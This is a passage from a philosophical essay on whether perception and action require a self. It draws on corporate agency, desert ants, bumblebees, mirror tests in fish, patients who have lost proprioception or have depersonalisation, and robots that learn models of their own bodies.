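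But doing that requires knowing who in the belief, if anyone, is the agent. Al is the agent in his own belief about Al, but nobody is the agent in Betty's belief about Al. Both sides therefore rely on whose belief it is, Ninan to distinguish between the beliefs and Cappelen and Dever to distinguish between the believers.

A builder might prefer Ninan's way of dividing things up. If she is making a thousand hiking robots, she can give them all the rule "If a bear is chasing me, roll up", and each copy will protect the robot it runs on. With impersonal beliefs, each robot would need a rule containing its own name, or some other connection between its name and its body. This is a reason to prefer the first design for agents that reason about what to do, the only agents Ninan discusses, but it doesn't show that the second is impossible.

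### Companies without a first person

Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, offer an exception that doesn't involve gods or imaginary robots. Their argument is short:

1. Corporations don't have first-person mental states.
2. Corporations can act.
3. So first-person mental states are not essential for action.

For the first premise, Cappelen and Dever apply several accounts of first-person states to Apple. On one account, such a state represents things from where the agent is. But it isn't clear that Apple is anywhere, and it doesn't learn about the world by looking out from a particular place. On another, the state connects objects to the agent's body, as when Perry has to find the buttons on a fax machine, but Apple has no body in the ordinary sense. On a third, first-person thoughts represent other things explicitly and leave the thinker out. Cappelen and Dever don't see how one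 could tell which parts of a company's thoughts are explicit.

The last account is about special ways of knowing oneself. Apple may learn its own profits in a different way than it learns Google's, but it could act on its own figures just as well if it had to read them in the *Wall Street Journal*.

The second premise needs more defence, because one might say that only the people in a company act. But a company's action can go against what all its members intend. Suppose every member of Apple's board secretly wants the price of the iPhone to go up. Each wrongly thinks the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports, so they all vote for a price cut, and Apple cuts the price. A company could even act after all its members had died, for example if its software bought shares in a rival once the price fell far enough. Cappelen and Dever also note that we blame companies and explain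 what they do by their reasons, which we don't do with refrigerators.

A critic can reply that Apple acts only because people carry out its decisions, and that these people need first-person thoughts. Cappelen and Dever answer that the critic has then conceded that Apple itself can act without such thoughts. They add that if our limbs had turned out to contain little gnomes that carried out our wishes, we would still have been acting. Nothing in Perry's story suggests that the gnomes would need first-person thoughts, so they could be little computers. Similarly, a company could consist entirely of robots.

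At this point the argument can't persuade anyone who thinks a computer needs a self to react coherently. The human version of Apple contains many selves, and the robot version works as an example only if machines without selves can do the same work. We also learn little about perception from the example, since the employees are the ones who read the reports and watch the market.

Companies can get into the same position as Perry in the supermarket. Imagine a chemical firm that pays investigators to find out who is polluting a river. They trace the pollution to a plant with an unfamiliar name, and the firm prepares to sue the owner. Then a clerk discovers that the firm bought the plant last year, so the firm drops the case and repairs the leak. To react sensibly, the firm needed someone to check a record of which plants it owned, and that record is a self-representation. But the firm could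 have bought raw materials and set prices without the record, and one such action is enough for Cappelen and Dever's argument.

They also discuss the difficulty that the more closely a company's actions resemble a person's, the easier it is to say that the company has first-person states after all. They answer that people's actions don't require such states either, so the resemblance doesn't count against their view. If that answer fails, they would settle for saying that there is no real difference between having first-person states and lacking them.

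Their conclusion is about action in general, including action done for reasons. If Apple's price cut is a genuine action and Apple has no first-person states, then some actions don't require such states. Human action might still depend on them, just as humans need aircraft to fly although birds don't.

### Why "now" is harder to leave out

"Now" might be essential to action even if "I" isn't. In Ismael and Pollock's design, the idle spectator has "now" long before any robot needs "I", and even the chess program has to mark one position as the current one. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher David Owens, who holds that agents must think of times as "now" and "then" to act on what they know. They reject his view too, because they don't think any indexical is essential.

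Their inventory could include times. At nine in the morning, Perry's professor intends that he go to the meeting at noon, but his inventory contains only what he can do at nine. At noon it contains going to the meeting at noon, which matches his intention, so he gets up. On this model he doesn't have to think "The meeting starts now".

But something has to change at noon, because the professor's belief about the meeting and his desire to attend are the same as they were at nine. "I" doesn't raise this problem, because David is the same person all day. A builder can connect a robot's intentions to its own arms once, and the connection stays right for as long as the robot has those arms. But a fixed connection to the present that is right at noon is wrong a minute later, so she has to give the robot a clock or make it respond to signals as they arrive.

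In a sense, then, all action depends on the present, even action not done for a reason. An animal that dodged at random times would usually fail to avoid the ball. But its behaviour only has to keep pace with events, so the present can remain implicit, as the chicken's position in front of its corn does.

A system needs a marker for the present once it also keeps records of the past. If a car stores yesterday's camera pictures in the same form as today's and can't tell them apart, it will brake for a ball that somebody has already picked up. Similarly, a system needs an "I" once it keeps records about several agents and has to find the ones about itself. But a car that drives alone and remembers yesterday's ball needs to mark only the time.

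## What animals and people with a reduced sense of self can do

A desert ant also forages alone and has to keep track of where it has been. *Cataglyphis* ants live on North African salt pans with few landmarks or none. Their trips can be up to 1,200 metres long, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*. An ant that has found food runs straight home instead of retracing its winding path.

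### The ant's way home

The ant keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has walked, using the sun and the polarised light of the sky as a compass. The result is a "home vector", which *Walking on inclines* defines as the direction and distance of the nest from the ant's current position.

Suppose an ant walks 3 metres east from its nest and then 4 metres north. The nest is now 3 metres west and 4 metres south, so the straight route home is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres long. Even after a real trip with hundreds of turns, the ant needs only one direction and one distance to get home.

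If someone picks this ant up and puts it down 10 metres further east, the nest is now 13 metres to the west and 4 metres to the south. The ant still walks 3 metres west and 4 metres south, so it arrives 10 metres east of the nest and starts searching there.

Biologists use this mistake to measure what the ant has recorded. Sommer and Wehner (2004), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, caught ants at a feeder and released them in a channel parallel to the one they had come through. Wittlinger et al. (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, used the same method to find out how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder, caught them there, and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut their legs down to stumps. Then they released the ants in the parallel channel and noted where each one stopped running and began to pace back and forth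 in search of the nest.

The altered ants later went back into the nest. When they had walked to the feeder again, this time on their stilts or stumps, Wittlinger et al. repeated the test. Each group had 25 ants, and the table gives the median distance at which they searched.

| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way back | Where the ants searched |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10.20 m |
| Normal | Stilts | 15.30 m |
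| Normal | Stumps | 5.75 m |
| Stilts | Stilts | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | Stumps | 10.25 m |

The natural explanation is that the ants measure distance in strides. A normal ant's stride averaged 13.0 millimetres, so 10.2 metres takes about 785 strides. The same number of strides would cover 6.7 metres on stumps, where the average stride was 8.6 millimetres, and 11.6 metres on stilts, where it was 14.8. The ants on stumps went fairly close to the predicted distance, but the ants on stilts went much farther than predicted. Wittlinger et al. could raise their prediction for the stilts to 14.25 metres only by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 metres a second, although they averaged 0.29. Still, ants that used the same legs both ways went the right distance, which is hard to explain if they weren't registering strides in some way.

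The second test shows that an ant doesn't need to know the length of its legs to get home. Registering strides is enough, as long as its legs stay the same length throughout the trip. The length cancels out, as the width of the ball does when someone sees how soon it will arrive. An ant whose self-model included the length of its legs could have allowed for its new stilts. These ants evidently had no such model, or couldn't update it in time.

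Ants also measure distance by the streaming of the ground past their eyes (*Two distance memories in desert ants*). The neuroscientist John Tuthill adds, in *This paper changed my life*, that they can estimate distance while a nestmate is carrying them. So the home vector can include movement that the ant's own legs didn't produce. Nobody yet knows which neurons register the strides.

One could read the home vector as "the nest is 5 metres that way", which mentions only the nest, or as "I am 5 metres from the nest", which also mentions the ant. The ant gets home either way, because it keeps only one vector and that vector steers only its own legs. The ant has information about where the nest is relative to itself, but nothing in these experiments requires a separate symbol for the ant.

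The record gives the ant's behaviour some coherence over time, since an ant may zigzag for hours before it heads home. But the ant can use the record without thinking of itself as the same ant that left the nest in the morning.

### Bees that fly sideways

Whether a gap is wide enough for a bumblebee depends on the bee's size, a problem that the ants' strides avoid. In *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020) trained bees to fly through a tunnel between their hive and a foraging area. They occasionally blocked the tunnel with a wall that had a gap 20 to 60 millimetres wide in it. The bees' wingspans ranged from about 18 to 33 millimetres, so a gap that gave one bee plenty of room could be a tight fit for another.

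The bees flew from side to side in front of the gap before going through. If it was narrow, they turned their bodies, and in extreme cases flew through completely sideways. This helps because a bumblebee's body is only about half as long as its wingspan. In over 400 flights, all the bees got through, even when the gap was narrower than their wingspan. When the gap exactly matched their wingspan, their wings hit the edges in about 40 percent of flights.

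How long the bees scanned a gap and how much they turned depended on the gap's width divided by the bee's wingspan. A 40-millimetre gap is twice the wingspan of a 20-millimetre bee, but only one and a third times that of a 30-millimetre bee. On the curve that Ravi and colleagues fitted to their data, the larger bee would scan this gap for about twice as long as the smaller one.

Similarly, people start turning their shoulders when an opening is less than about 1.3 times their own width, whether they are broad or narrow, as Giurfa and Luyat (2021) note in *Gap affordance judgments in bumblebees*.

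Ravi and colleagues say we can't conclude that a bee knows how big it is, and they suggest how it could judge the width of a gap without knowing. If a bee drifts sideways at 4 of its own wingspans a second and takes a quarter of a second to get from one edge of the gap to the other, the gap is 4 × 0.25 = 1 wingspan wide. If the bee's brain has learned from experience to register speed in wingspans, every width it works out will be in wingspans too. Giurfa and Luyat point out that smaller bees fly faster, so the motion a bee sees may already depend on its size. They leave open whether bees are aware of their own size.

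If a brain's tuning to its own wingspan affects only how a bee flies through gaps, the tuning is just part of a skill. A defender of the old argument could say that such a brain still contains a self-representation, but this seems too generous. It would be different if the bee could use the same information for something else, such as judging whether a hole was big enough to nest in. People can use information about their size for different purposes. But after putting on a rucksack, they too may need to recalibrate what they see to their new width, according to *Information Is Where You Find It*.

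### Animals that stand in their own way

In a harder test, the animal's own weight is the obstacle. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that toddlers have trouble handing over a blanket they are sitting on. Until they are about 18 to 24 months old, they pull at it and eventually give up.

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, gave a version of this task to 12 Asian elephants. Each elephant stood on a rubber mat and had to pass a stick to a person in front of it. When a rope tied the stick to the mat, the elephants got off the mat in an average of 42.33 out of 48 trials, compared with 3.25 when the stick was loose. In a third condition, the elephants could pass a stick without leaving the mat, but an experimenter tugged at the mat under their feet. They got off in an average of 12.08 trials. Six of the 12 elephants solved the problem on their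 first attempt.

But the elephants might simply have moved to get a better angle on a stick that was stuck. To rule this out, Dale and Plotnik would have had to fix the stick to something other than the mat, but they couldn't find an object too heavy for an elephant to move.

Dogs are easier to hold back. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, asked dogs on a mat to hand a toy to their owners. They fastened the toy either to the mat or to the ground in front of it. In the first trial, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, but only 14 of 32 did when the toy was attached to the ground. Over all the trials, they also left sooner when the toy was attached to the mat, and more often with the toy still in their mouths. The dogs whose toy was stuck to the ground usually let go first, as if they had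 given up. (A few dogs dropped out of the analysis because they pulled the fastening out of the ground.)

Lenkei and colleagues conclude that dogs understand that their own bodies are in the way. When an experimenter tugged the mat under the dogs' feet, only 5 of 49 stepped off, so the feeling under their paws doesn't explain the result by itself. But the dogs weren't trying to lift anything during the tugging. A dog could pass the test with the simpler rule "if pulling something makes the floor under you move, step off it". It would have to connect its own pull with the mat's movement, but it wouldn't need an image of itself standing there.

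Even on this reading, the dogs do more than an early Roomba caught on a rug tassel, because they solve a problem that they are causing. To do that, they need information about what their own bodies are doing to the mat. The experiment is therefore better evidence for self-representation than anything the ants or bees do, but it doesn't show that dogs have first-person thoughts. A dog that stays on the mat can also still see the toy, grip it and pull.

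### The fish in the mirror

The best-known test for self-representation in animals uses a mirror. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it with chimpanzees in 1970. An experimenter lets an animal get used to a mirror, then puts a coloured mark on a part of its body it can see only in the mirror, such as the forehead. The animal passes if it touches the mark or tries to remove it only when the mirror is there. *Conscious birds* explains that researchers have commonly taken a pass to mean that a species is self-aware and a failure to mean that it isn't.

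Researchers have reported that apes, dolphins, elephants, magpies and, most recently, a beluga whale have passed the mark test. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of four belugas at the New York Aquarium used a mirror to examine themselves, and that one of these two passed one of several mark tests.

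The most disputed case is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. It can't touch its own throat, but it can scrape its throat on the ground. The first paper on the fish, *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, explains that one advantage of choosing a wrasse is that it should bite the mirror if it mistakes its reflection for another fish with a parasite.

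*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reports that all 14 wrasses given a brown mark on the throat scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) review this and later work in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, and count 37 passes among 38 fish with brown marks. None of the ten fish with blue or green marks scraped its throat. A brown spot looks like a parasite, whereas a blue or green one apparently doesn't bother the fish. The researchers infer that many other species may have failed the test because the mark meant nothing to them. Gorillas, for instance, have failed many mark tests, perhaps because they tend not to look each other in the face.

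In most of these experiments, the animals had days or weeks to get used to the mirror. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025), Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues marked nine wrasses before the fish had ever seen a mirror. At first, seven attacked their reflections. Later, all nine approached the mirror, tilted their bodies and watched the image, as if to check whether it moved with them. Six then began scraping their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the quickest after about half an hour. Days later, three fish carried pieces of shrimp upwards, dropped them near the mirror and followed them down, apparently watching the reflection.

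Sogawa and colleagues think the fish must already have had a sense of self, because they learned too quickly to have acquired one from the mirror. The speed alone is weak evidence for this, since half an hour may be long enough for a fish to learn that the image moves whenever it does, and then to treat a spot on the image's throat as a spot on its own.

The photographs are better evidence. After passing the mirror test, wrasses attacked pictures of unfamiliar fish but not pictures of themselves, or of their own face on a stranger's body. They also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown spot on the throat, but not after seeing a stranger with the same spot. Familiarity might explain why they didn't attack their own faces, but the scraping is harder to explain that way. A photograph doesn't move, so they couldn't have recognised themselves by matching movements.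 If these results hold up, the fish has a lasting image of its own face and uses it to act, which makes the image a self-representation in this report's sense. Only fish that had already used a mirror recognised their photographs, so the image presumably came from the mirror. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) claim in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* that such fish also form a mental image of their body size.

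Not everyone accepts this. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary on the first wrasse experiments, says it takes "generous interpretations" to count the fish's behaviour as self-inspection. The fish swim upside down and repeat some odd movements hundreds of times a day, but the commentary considers it speculative to say they are testing their reflections. The later experiments with colours and photographs answer part of this criticism. According to *Simian Selves*, Gallup still accepted self-recognition only in great apes half a century after his first experiment.

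However this dispute ends, the mirror test offers little support for the claim that reacting to the world requires a self. Kohda and colleagues report that even among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass, and the elephants that fail presumably find water as well as the others. Either these elephants represent themselves and the test misses it, or they find water without representing themselves. A wrasse that attacks its reflection has mistaken itself for a rival, much as Mach mistook himself for a shabby pedagogue, but it could clean other fish well before anyone showed it a mirror.

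In one experiment, some marmosets had learned to use a mirror to find hidden food, so they could work out where things were from a reflection. But when researchers put a dot of chocolate cream on their faces, they tried to eat it off the mirror.

### Whose hand is it?

Newborn babies can't pass the mirror test either, but they already have to deal with touches from their own hands. A newborn touched near the mouth may turn its head, open its mouth and stick out its tongue. This rooting reflex helps it find a nipple. The psychologist Philippe Rochat and others have used the reflex to study whether babies distinguish their own touch from somebody else's.

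*The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants* describes a recent version with preterm babies. An examiner either touched a baby near the mouth or guided the baby's own hand there. Because preterm babies have weak muscle tone, the researchers mainly looked for an open mouth or a protruding tongue without a head turn. Of 27 babies, 18 responded this way more to their own hand than to the examiner's touch. This result is suggestive but not strong on its own, since 27 coin tosses would give 18 or more heads about one time in sixteen.

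The researchers see early signs of sensory self-awareness here, but the baby's brain could respond to a combination of sensations without representing whose hand it is. A baby's own hand on its cheek produces sensations in both the hand and the cheek, while an examiner's finger produces one only in the cheek. A copied motor command, like the one that dampens a singing cricket's hearing, probably isn't involved, because the examiner moved the baby's hand.

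According to *Body Representations, Peripersonal Space, and the Self*, Rochat goes further, arguing that babies experience their own bodies as organised wholes from the first day of life and that learning depends on this sense of unity. The overview also describes babies a few weeks old who often touched their own bodies, reaching about twenty different places with each hand. Such touching would be a good way to acquire a map of one's body, so it doesn't show whether the babies already had one.

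### Moving by sight

When Ian Waterman, called IW in research papers, was 19, a viral infection destroyed the nerve fibres that carried information about movement, position and light touch from below his neck. His motor nerves still worked, but at first he couldn't make any controlled movement. With his eyes closed, he doesn't know where his arms and legs are. He taught himself to move again over several years, mainly by watching his limbs and thinking about how they should move (*Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*).

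He still has to plan every movement, and even sitting takes attention. A head cold can send him to bed, because he can't move if he can't think, according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*.

Defenders of the old argument could cite the early part of this story. When Waterman lost a great deal of information about himself, he also lost the ability to move coherently. He could still see a cup and presumably knew it was in front of him, but he couldn't guide his hand to it without knowing where his hand was. This supports the argument if "self" is taken in its weakest sense, because a creature needs self-relative information to reach for things.

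Waterman's case doesn't support the claim that reacting to the world requires a self in the stronger senses, though. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he forgot who he was or stopped thinking about himself in the first person, yet he couldn't stand up. In healthy people, signals from muscles and joints correct movements without conscious thought. Waterman lost these signals and had to replace this implicit self-relation with deliberate thoughts about his limbs, so he now needs more self-representation than other people to make the same movements.

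The replacement doesn't work equally well for everyone. A woman known as GL has a similar condition that reaches higher, up to her mouth, and she never regained the ability to walk unaided. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that she gave up walking because it took so much effort. She could still reach for things as accurately as other people when she could see, but made larger errors when she couldn't (*Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?*).

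Missing body signals can even help with one kind of task. When people mentally rotate a hand, the position of their own hands affects how well they do. *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* found no such effect in Waterman, who was also more accurate than the comparison groups. Other people apparently draw on signals from their own bodies during the task, though they would do better without them.

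### Knowing without feeling

People with depersonalisation lose the feeling of being themselves, but they don't necessarily lose information about their bodies, as Waterman did. They may feel like robots, or as if they were watching someone else live their lives. One person quoted in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* says, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control".

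Depersonalisation is common and can follow stress, trauma or drug use. For some people it becomes a lasting disorder. *Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* notes that people with the disorder don't lose touch with reality, so a man who feels like a robot doesn't believe that he is one.

A person who feels absent from her own life can still walk down a corridor, understand an interviewer's questions and describe her condition in detail. This looks like a direct counterexample to the claim that acting coherently requires a sense of self. If perceptions needed the feeling of being a subject to be useful, she should have trouble with all three activities.

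But depersonalisation makes life harder. In interviews reported in *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions*, people said it interfered with their relationships and their confidence in their abilities. One described struggling to introduce herself to someone new because she felt as if she were speaking on somebody else's behalf. The symptoms listed in *For-me-ness* include problems with attention and thinking, numbed emotions, and distorted perceptions of space and sound. Any of these could disrupt daily life, so it is hard to know how much of the trouble comes from the missing sense of self.

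*Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause. Healthy people gazed into a mirror until they felt detached from themselves. Their sense of controlling their actions then weakened, both by their own account and on an indirect measure. The paper suggests that such states may hinder people from planning and acting. This may be true, but the experiment measured the sense of agency rather than the ability to plan or act, and someone can feel less in control of her hand while still moving it exactly as she wants.

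It also matters which kind of self these people have lost. The man who says he doesn't feel in control is having a first-person thought, and he is right that it is about him. Another person, quoted in *It Is Movement All the Way Down*, says that looking in the mirror doesn't feel like looking at herself. Unlike Mach on his bus, she has recognised the reflection as her own, so she still has a self-representation but lacks some of the feeling of being a self.

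Some accounts describe depersonalisation as too much self-observation. *Self, Me, or I?* reports that people with the disorder have a weaker sense of their own bodies and life stories but a stronger sense of watching themselves from outside. People with depersonalisation are therefore poor examples of creatures that represent nothing about themselves.

Even the feeling may not be entirely gone. Zahavi holds that every experience is given as someone's own, and he denies that this basic for-me-ness can fail in depersonalisation. If he is right, these people still have the most minimal kind of self, so they can't show whether perception needs it. *For-me-ness* explains that if for-me-ness can't fail, it can't be what changes in depersonalisation, and if it does fail, not every experience has it. Someone who accepts that it can't fail can still claim that all conscious perception involves a self,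 but can't use these patients as evidence for that claim.

### When the self seems to vanish

Some people say that under psychedelic drugs or in deep meditation, their sense of self disappears completely and their experience continues without an owner. If they are right, conscious perception can occur without a sense of self. Most cases of depersonalisation don't support so strong a conclusion.

These reports are harder to use as evidence about action. Meditators usually sit still, and people who have taken a large dose of a psychedelic may just lie down, so neither has much to react to. People also give these reports afterwards, so they must have kept some record of the episode and now take it to be about themselves. A better test would be to throw a ball at someone whose sense of self had vanished. If he dodged, he would have used information about where the ball was relative to him without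 feeling that he had a self, but his brain might still have been representing his body.

Rosenfield's patient Mr Baud had severe amnesia, and his specific memories went back only about twenty seconds. He could still think about himself and his habits in the first person, but he lacked a record of what he had done.

This hardly matters for catching a ball, because a throw lasts only a few seconds. The record that keeps behaviour on course for longer doesn't have to consist of memories like the ones Baud lost. An ant running home across the salt pan, for example, may have no record of its morning except a direction and a distance.

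## Robots and language models

Biologists have to use an ant's mistakes to infer what it records about itself, but engineers can often read a robot's program. This makes machines useful for testing the old argument, as long as we know what would count as a self in a program.

### What would count as a self in a program

The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives a modest definition of a self-model. For him, a computational model is a system used to predict the behavior of another system that it resembles. It is a self-model if the system using it is also the system it models. He wants to take the mystery out of the idea, so he uses ordinary examples. A computer that keeps an inventory of office furniture may list itself, along with the fact that a smaller, faster machine will replace it in six months.

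He also imagines a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. Its model of the scene contains a symbol R for the robot and a symbol B for the bomb, and it predicts that B will explode. Whether R survives depends on whether R rolls away, which depends on what the robot decides, which depends on what its model predicts. The robot can't escape this circle by simulating itself, because the simulated R would soon have to simulate itself too. Its model therefore has to leave R's next move open. The robot can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it rolls away, which is enough to make the robot leave.

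This gives a planner a reason to treat the symbol for itself differently from its other symbols. It can predict what the bomb will do, but it has to treat its own next action as undecided. McDermott thinks free will comes down to this. Simpler behaviour can work without such a symbol. He notes that a reflex can pull a robot's arm away from something hot, but getting out of a burning building takes a long series of planned steps.

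McDermott also answers Ismael and Pollock's worry that a robot's "I" might refer to nothing. A computer file consists of blocks of data scattered over the disk, plus a record of which blocks belong together. Without the record there would be only unrelated blocks, so the record helps create the file it describes. Similarly, a robot may behave as a single agent partly because its self-model describes it as one.

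People often act without consulting what they know about their own situation. McDermott once used the bathroom on the floor below his because someone was cleaning the one on his own floor. He was surprised that a familiar sign was missing, and afterwards he set off towards his office as if he were still upstairs. He could have told anyone who asked which floor he was on, but he wasn't using that knowledge to find his way. He suspects that he doesn't use it on ordinary days either, when he ends up in the right place and explains the walk by his beliefs and intentions.

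Donald Perlis (1997), in *Consciousness as Self-Function*, asks for more than a self-model of this kind. In his example, a robot called Ralph has a broken arm. If Ralph's program connects "I" to his own body, he can order a replacement, but he could order one for another robot, Sue, in much the same way. If he needs the arm within 24 hours, however, the time he spends deciding how to order it counts against the deadline. Monitoring his deciding also takes time, and so does monitoring the monitoring. Perlis concludes that Ralph has to treat all this as one process that refers to itself, including that very act of referring. Perlis calls this *strong self-reference* and gives "I am now speaking English" as an everyday example. He suggests that consciousness consists in strong self-reference, though he admits that he can't define it precisely and that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to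 build a machine that had it.

A timer would be a simpler way to stop the regress. If delivery takes 20 hours, Ralph has 4 hours to decide. His designer could set a timer for three and a half hours and have him order the best arm he has found by then. The spare half hour covers the time it takes to run the timer, so nothing has to monitor it. One of McDermott's ordinary self-models, slightly more sophisticated than the timer, belongs to a robot that estimates whether further planning would save more time than it takes.

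Perlis doesn't claim that picking up and using information requires strong self-reference. He points out that robot cameras already followed people around a room without anyone thinking the robots were aware of the people, and calls this "perceptual management". A praying mantis, with only about 100,000 neurons, can dive out of the way of a bat, and Perlis takes no side on whether it is conscious.

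McDermott thinks an agent needs a self to notice its own mistakes. Suppose you see a man's grey hair and conclude that he is old, then find out that he is 25. To correct yourself, you have to recognise that you held a false belief. Otherwise, the man would seem to have become younger. This resembles the Kantian point about the stone that feels heavier at the end of the day. But a creature can avoid an error without being able to recognise one. Archer fish shoot down insects above the water, although light bends at the surface and makes the insects appear in the wrong place. McDermott supposes that their visual systems evolved to correct for this, so the fish never have to work out that an insect was not where it appeared to be.

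### How a robot found out its own shape

In 2006, the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. It could sense the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body, but its program didn't contain a description of how its parts fitted together. It found out in six steps:

1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
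2. Its program created 15 candidate self-models, which were simulated bodies with the parts connected in different ways, and adjusted them to fit the record.
3. The program looked for a movement whose result the candidates disagreed about as much as possible.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the candidates to fit the new result too.
5. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate candidate and tried out ways of moving forward in simulation.
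6. The robot used the best one it had found.

The third step saves a lot of time. Suppose one candidate has a leg on the left of the body and another has it on the right. If both predict that a movement will leave the body level, trying that movement won't help the robot choose between them. If one predicts a tilt to the left and the other a tilt to the right, a single trial is strong evidence against one of them. According to Scientific American, Bongard compared the process to natural selection, because the models that fit the evidence survive and the others die off. In 30 runs of each method, the robot identified the arrangement of its parts more often when it chose its movements this way than when it made the same number of random movements.

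The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its best model, kept the arrangement of the parts and allowed their lengths to change. It detected that one leg was shorter and computed a new gait. Before the damage, the robot had thrown itself forward a bit like an inchworm. With the new gait it hobbled forward, though not exactly as far as its model predicted. A robot without a self-model could also have found a new gait by trial and error, though the researchers say this takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests.

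This robot recovered because it had a self-model that it could revise and plan with, whereas an early Roomba with a broken wheel kept driving in circles. But the model represented only the robot's body, not the program doing the modelling. The robot also never had to work out whose body it was, because the program was wired to only one set of motors.

### Which of these bodies is mine?

Newer robots can learn self-models from camera images. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a legged robot with twelve motors and one camera on its body. A network takes five successive images and a proposed motor command, and predicts how the robot's position and orientation will change. Before each move, the robot compares up to a hundred commands and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

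The robot's network can use the way the ground streams past the camera, as Gibson's walker and an optical mouse do. Unlike the mouse, it also predicts movements that the robot hasn't made yet. If the robot then moves differently than predicted, something may have broken, and retraining the network on new images can restore the robot's ability to walk. Other robots detect damage without a camera. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method in which a damaged robot keeps using its old gait while its motion sensors record how it moves. A program then compares the recording with simulations of likely kinds of damage to work out which limb has failed.

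These robots don't have to work out which body is theirs, but a humanoid robot that sees itself among other figures does. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed a robot with 29 joints and a person in view of a fixed camera. Like Ismael and Pollock's robot on the ceiling, the robot had to find its own body in a picture taken from somewhere else. It had only the pictures, its joint angles and the direction it was facing, with no labels marking its body and no description of what it looked like.

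If the robot has its right arm up and its left knee bent, one of the two figures in the current picture has that posture. In a picture from another moment, probably neither does. The researchers therefore trained a network to match each set of joint angles with the picture from the same moment rather than pictures from other moments. To do this well, the network had to rely on the figure whose posture changed with the joint angles. On new pictures, it picked the correct figure 99.69 per cent of the time when the other was human, and 99.50 per cent of the time in a simulation where the other was an identical robot.

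The robot then used these choices to learn a self-model, which predicts the space its body will fill for any set of joint angles. With this model, it got its hand close enough to switch on a night-light in 44 of 50 trials. When it first had to put its arm through a hole in a board, it succeeded in 10 of 14 trials. The model covers shape but not weight or balance, so the robot needed external support while it imitated a person's whole-body movements.

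Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot mistakes another body for its own. They swapped the two figures in some of the pictures that the self-model learned from. After a few swaps, the predicted body had ghostly extra parts where the other figure stood. When the figures were swapped in half the pictures, the overlap between the predicted body and the real one fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. The robot therefore has to identify its body correctly before it can learn much about it.

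The robot's sense of which body is its own, if we want to call it that, is limited to the present. The robot identifies its body anew in each picture, so it doesn't have to regard itself as the same robot it picked out a minute ago. The method would also fail if two identical robots danced in step while facing the same way, because the network ignores where a figure is standing.

A self-model can also look right but be inaccurate. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. Their pictures of the arm matched the camera's about equally well, but one model's estimate of the position of the arm's end was off by an average of 34.19 millimetres, and the other's by 2.49. When the arm reached for 200 targets, it missed every one by more when using the less accurate model.

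The robot couldn't have discovered this from the model, because both models predicted that the planned movement would bring the arm to within about 0.03 millimetres of the target. Somebody had to measure where the arm ended up. On a real arm, Chen and Tan's method predicted positions better than a conventional calibrated model, with a median error of 6.4 millimetres compared with 11.7. But on the 12 targets that both could reach, the conventional model was slightly more accurate. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred images and cluttered backgrounds also degrade visual self-models.

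### A network that doesn't record that it acted

The engineers of these robots chose to give their programs a self-model. In *From Prediction to Self*, a preprint from June 2026, independent researcher Ye (2026) asks when a network that learns to predict its inputs will also come to represent that it is the one acting. The preprint describes a toy world in which a small network with 192 internal values predicts four wavy signals and changes one of them through its own output.

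Ye reports that the network learned to allow for its own output when making predictions. Ye also tested whether the network represented that it had acted, using a probe, a simple program that learns to read information from a network's internal state. In the 50 steps after the network stopped acting, the probe detected the recent action only 12.3 per cent of the time, although Ye had trained the network to retain this information. The figure rose to 56.5 per cent when Ye gave the network an extra input, a running trace of how strongly it had been acting.

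That improvement is unsurprising, because the trace is itself a record of the network's actions. It shrinks by 5 per cent a step, so about 8 per cent of it remains after 50 steps. Adding it is a little like giving Rosenfield's patient Mr Baud a diary. The low figure is more interesting, because it suggests that a system can correct for its own actions without keeping any readable record that it acted, as one might expect from the speakerphone.

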